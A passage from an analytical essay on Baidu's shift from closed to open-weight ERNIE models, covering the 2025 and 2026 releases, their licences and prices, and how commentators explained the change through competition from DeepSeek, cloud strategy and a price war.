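In the same answer, Li said he did not think open source was "the key for value creation". He said the best model for a customer might be small and open or large, expensive and closed, and that either is worth having if it creates more value than it costs. This is the closest he came to taking back the remark about an IQ tax, since by this test an open model can be a sensible purchase, but he did not mention the remark. Li could have drawn the lesson about fine-tuning that Liu reports from November 2026 without changing his mind about closed models.

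## What Baidu opened, what it kept closed, and how commentators read the change

### The June 2025 release

On 30 June 2025, Baidu released ten versions of ERNIE 4.5 for developers to download, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Baidu called the models "fully open source" on GitHub, but specified that it meant the "pretrained weights and inference code" (the code for deployment). It also released tools for adapting and deploying the models. Baidu kept the training data private, as Li acknowledged that November. The release therefore belongs in the G7's Open Weights category, and "open weight", the term Li called more exact, describes it well.

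Baidu also held back X1, its competitor to DeepSeek's R1, according to The Decoder. Developers instead got something closer to a rival for DeepSeek's V3.

The larger versions are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number active mostly determines how much computation each token takes. Baidu's download page for the largest text-only version, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*, lists 300 billion parameters in total and 47 billion active. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion in total and 37 billion active. At the same precision, the ERNIE model therefore needs less than half as much memory as DeepSeek V3 but about a quarter more computation per token.

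By Baidu's figures, ERNIE beat V3 on 22 of 28 benchmarks. Both were base models, without the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and V3 was already six months old. The Decoder noted the lack of published comparisons with R1 or with leading closed models such as OpenAI's o3. Baidu had probably matched a strong open model with a smaller one, but it gave no evidence of having caught up with the best models of June 2025.

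Running the 300-billion-parameter version is expensive. Baidu suggests using sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or eight if the user compresses the weights. At $2 an hour per GPU, the price in the earlier example, eight would cost about $11,500 a month even if nobody used the model. Li's 2024 warning about idle chips applies fully to a small company that rents machines for this model, though it hardly applies to the 0.3-billion-parameter version, which can run on an ordinary laptop.

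### Baidu's releases after June 2025

Baidu did not go on to open everything. Its main releases since ERNIE 4.5 first appeared are:

| Date | Model | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 and X1 | Chatbot and API |
| 30 June 2025 | ERNIE 4.5, ten versions | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| November 2025 | ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| November 2025 | ERNIE 5.0 | Chatbot and API |
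| 5 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Weights, Baidu's own licence |
| 11 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Web and API |
| 24 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Weights, Apache 2.0 |

Baidu released two models two days apart in November 2025. The first was a small open reasoning model that can interpret images and charts and runs on a single GPU. The second was its new flagship, ERNIE 5.0, which handles text, images, audio and video. Baidu kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private. VentureBeat described this as a "two-track approach" of expensive hosted models and free open ones. ERNIE 5.0 cost $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens, seven to eight times the price of ERNIE 4.5 Turbo.

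Baidu did share some of its methods. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a way to train a large model and a family of smaller ones of different sizes in a single run. That could make a two-track approach cheaper, because a company that trains a large model to sell would get the smaller ones along with it.

A year later Baidu opened ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. TMTPost's *百度开源最新基座模型文心5.5 Flash Base* reports that the model has 280 billion parameters, with 14 billion active per token, and that Baidu trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens. It is a base model, so developers have to train it further before it is much use as an assistant.

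Reports differ on the licence for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) calls it an open-source licence, while TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) says that Baidu wrote its own licence and advises reading the terms before any commercial use. TrustList is only a software directory, but TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) also says that the base model has separate terms. If those terms restrict use, Flash Base belongs with Llama 2 in the G7's Weights Available category.

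Flash Preview is the same model with additional training for coding, office work and multi-step tasks. According to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), it was the first version of ERNIE 5.5 to receive this later stage of training. Baidu offered it through the API on 11 November and released the weights 13 days later, compared with a wait of 106 days for ERNIE 4.5. Baidu had therefore become much less protective of its head start, at least for this class of model.

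Baidu does not appear to have opened ERNIE 5.0 or any 5.x model larger than Flash. Its best model could still be an open one, since Flash Preview is a year newer than ERNIE 5.0 and may well beat it at some tasks, and Baidu has not released a larger ERNIE 5.5 in any form. But developers generally use the name "Flash" for fast, cheap models rather than their most capable ones. Other Chinese companies make a similar distinction. Alibaba, long the leading example of an open developer, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported.

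Baidu also continued to launch models as paid services. On 12 November 2026 it introduced two ERNIE models, one for fast reasoning and one for facial micro-expressions, and offered them to business customers through its cloud API, according to *National Business Daily*. Li said at the launch that Baidu would keep investing in more advanced foundation models while adapting others for particular applications. The newspaper's report doesn't mention plans to open any of them.

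### Pressure from DeepSeek and lost ground

Macao News' *Baidu ‘throws a Molotov’ into the AI world* (2025) presented the June release as a response to DeepSeek, and The Decoder wrote that DeepSeek had pressured Baidu to respond. Li himself said that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek, so the connection is not in doubt. But the commentators implied that Baidu acted out of weakness, whereas Li spoke of confidence.

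Much about Baidu's position in early 2025 supports this reading. Its advertising revenue was shrinking, although its cloud business was growing. Its chatbot had been one of the first in China, but Silicon UK reports that by January it had only 13 million monthly users, compared with 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao. Fortune noted that Qwen and then DeepSeek had become better known than ERNIE among developers.

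Baidu also seemed to be losing an important customer. The news site The Information reported that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was considering Baidu's competitors, particularly Alibaba. Baidu's shares fell as much as 3% on 12 February, according to Lim. On 13 February, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that his company was working with Apple, according to Fortune (2025). On 14 February, Baidu promised to open ERNIE 4.5.

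The timing suggests a link, but Li had already spoken warmly about open models in Dubai on 11 February, before the shares fell. Baidu may have known much earlier that the talks with Apple were going badly. Even so, publishing the weights would have done little to win Apple back if the model didn't work well enough on iPhones.

The loss of chatbot users is also a poor explanation for why Baidu opened the weights in particular. Doubao was the most popular chatbot in China, and ByteDance had not opened the model behind it. Baidu responded to the loss of users more directly by making its own chatbot free. The chatbot had about 23 million monthly users by June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others by open-sourcing Ernie* (2025). That was well above January's figure, and most or all of the growth came before anyone could download ERNIE 4.5.

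The growth did not last, or at least did not keep up with competitors'. According to figures cited by *China Entrepreneur*, Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen app had 166 million and DeepSeek had 127 million, while Baidu's ERNIE app had dropped out of the top ten. The magazine's sources suggest causes unrelated to whether Baidu released its models' weights. One person close to Baidu complained that it had so many overlapping AI products that people couldn't tell the names apart. A Baidu employee admitted to mostly using Doubao and DeepSeek for everyday questions.

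Baidu's lost ground therefore explains well why it was ready to change something in February 2025, but it explains the choice of open weights only if Baidu was worried about developers as well as chatbot users. Baidu had reason to worry about developers, as SiliconANGLE puts ERNIE's share of the API market at 18% in June 2025, about half of DeepSeek's 34%.

Zhou and Lin (2026) interpret the November 2026 releases similarly in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. They describe ERNIE as an early starter that never met expectations and was now quietly catching up, with speed, low cost and open weights as its selling points. They also note that in July Baidu had hired a new head of foundation models, Sun Tianxiang, who had led the development of MOSS, one of China's first open chatbots. The 2026 releases may owe as much to Sun as to any decision Li made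 in 2025.

### Developers and cloud customers

A more favourable interpretation is that Baidu gave up some API income to attract developers, who might later become cloud customers. SiliconANGLE suggests wider adoption could eventually earn Baidu more than API fees. The unnamed research head who spoke to *China Entrepreneur* thought closed models had protected Baidu's technology but slowed the growth of the community around it.

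The way Baidu released its models fits this reading well. It published ERNIE 4.5 in two formats, one for its own PaddlePaddle software and one for the much more widely used PyTorch. A company mainly interested in promoting PaddlePaddle might have offered only the first. Flash Preview also works with vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, neither of which Baidu controls. According to TrustList, Baidu presents Flash Base as a shared starting point for developers who want to fine-tune a model themselves without paying for the initial training.

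One week after Baidu released Flash Base, Li gave the talk that Liu reports. He listed the fine-tuning of open models among Baidu's early mistakes, for much the same reason he had given in 2024, that modified copies fall behind when the original model is upgraded. He added that effort had become scattered again when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) became fashionable. Baidu's business units all rushed into them, which spread resources thin and lowered the success rate, so managers began holding monthly meetings to make the units do fewer things.

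Li calls this a mistake just after inviting other companies to fine-tune Baidu's model, which is a little odd but not inconsistent. Baidu could assign fine-tuning to one central department that also had access to its newest models, whereas a hospital or a factory has no such department and may have specialized data that Baidu lacks. Li's experience is still a useful warning to the developers Baidu hopes to attract.

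Baidu can also make money from open models by running them for customers. For Flash Preview, it charges 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens at busy times, and half as much at quiet times, according to Zhou and Lin. It also offered a further temporary discount of 50%. Lower prices at quiet times encourage customers to use chips that would otherwise sit idle. This applies Li's 2024 argument about shared machines to a model whose weights anyone can download.

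Evidence that the strategy has worked is harder to find. In the first quarter of 2026, Baidu earned 13.6 billion yuan from AI, which was 52% of the revenue from its general business. About 65% of the AI revenue came from its cloud. Advertising revenue was down 22% on the year before, so Baidu had come to depend on the cloud, the business that open models should help. But the cloud was already growing quickly when ERNIE was closed, and the accounts don't show how many customers came because of the open models. The download page for the PyTorch version of the 300-billion-parameter model at one point showed only 1,318 downloads in a month. That does not suggest great enthusiasm, though it understates the model's use, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

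TechRadar's *Why Baidu’s Ernie matters more than DeepSeek*, an opinion piece by an executive at the AI company NetMind, adds an international motive. It argues that China can get around American sanctions by opening its models, because developers abroad will improve them on chips that Chinese companies cannot easily buy. SiliconANGLE suggests much the same. Li's comparison with Linux is a good reply, and Baidu would still need its own chips to train the next version.

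### A price war

Alec Strasmore, founder of the AI advisory firm Epic Loot, told CNBC that the June release was "a declaration of war on pricing." According to SiliconANGLE, he argued that startups would no longer have to pay high prices for powerful AI, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble defending their prices.

In April 2025, two months before it published any of the weights, Baidu introduced ERNIE 4.5 Turbo at 80% less than the original ERNIE 4.5, so it did not need an open model to fight a price war. Opening the model mainly made the low prices harder to reverse, because customers could move to another host or run ERNIE 4.5 themselves if Baidu later charged too much.

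The effect on American companies was smaller than Strasmore suggested. In November 2025, VentureBeat still listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, more than a hundred times the price of ERNIE 4.5 Turbo. Customers evidently did not see the two as substitutes. DeepSeek had also offered a strong, low-priced open model months earlier, so any pressure on American prices in mid-2025 is hard to attribute to Baidu.

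The price-war explanation does not fit ERNIE 5.0 well. Baidu priced it well above Turbo and kept its weights closed, which prevented other hosts from undercutting it. A year later, Flash Preview's standard peak-time price was a third of ERNIE 5.0's launch price. Baidu seems to compete on price with its cheaper models and charge more for its flagship when it can, as many companies do.

### Whether open models had become good enough

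Some analysts thought Baidu had simply recognized a change in what open models could do. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said DeepSeek had shown open models to be "as competitive and reliable as proprietary ones". OODA Loop notes that Su told CNBC this before the June release, so the comment was about Baidu's decision, not the finished models.

Su's point helps explain why customers would accept an open ERNIE and why Li could no longer easily dismiss such models as an IQ tax, but not why Baidu would want to give one away. If open models are as good as closed ones, a developer of closed models has a harder time charging for them, but it doesn't automatically gain anything by making its own models open. The commercial motive must come from elsewhere, such as the cloud business.

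Sean Ren, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told CNBC that each powerful open release from a major lab "raises the bar for the entire industry". He was describing the effect on competitors, particularly those that charge high prices for closed models, more than Baidu's motives. His claim is more convincing for DeepSeek's R1 than for ERNIE 4.5, which The Decoder judged strong but not the best overall. Still, Baidu's release added to the number of good free models, and a closed model worse than all of them would have become very hard to sell.

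Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made the strongest prediction, telling TechTarget that "open source is going to dominate". He thought Chinese companies were opening their models because they had realized "you can't just make money out of the model". That explanation fits ERNIE 4.5 well, because by June 2025 Baidu's customers had several free alternatives of similar quality. Baidu could not expect to earn much from access to the model and had more to gain from selling computing power and other services alongside it.

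But less than five months later, Baidu evidently thought it could still make money from ERNIE 5.0 by keeping it closed. Gualtieri's claim therefore seems too broad. A company gains little by keeping a model closed if customers can easily replace it with a free one, but it may still benefit for a while if the model does something the free ones can't. Baidu's choices since June 2025 mostly fit this pattern, although it opened Flash Preview so soon after launch that it can't have expected much from exclusive access.
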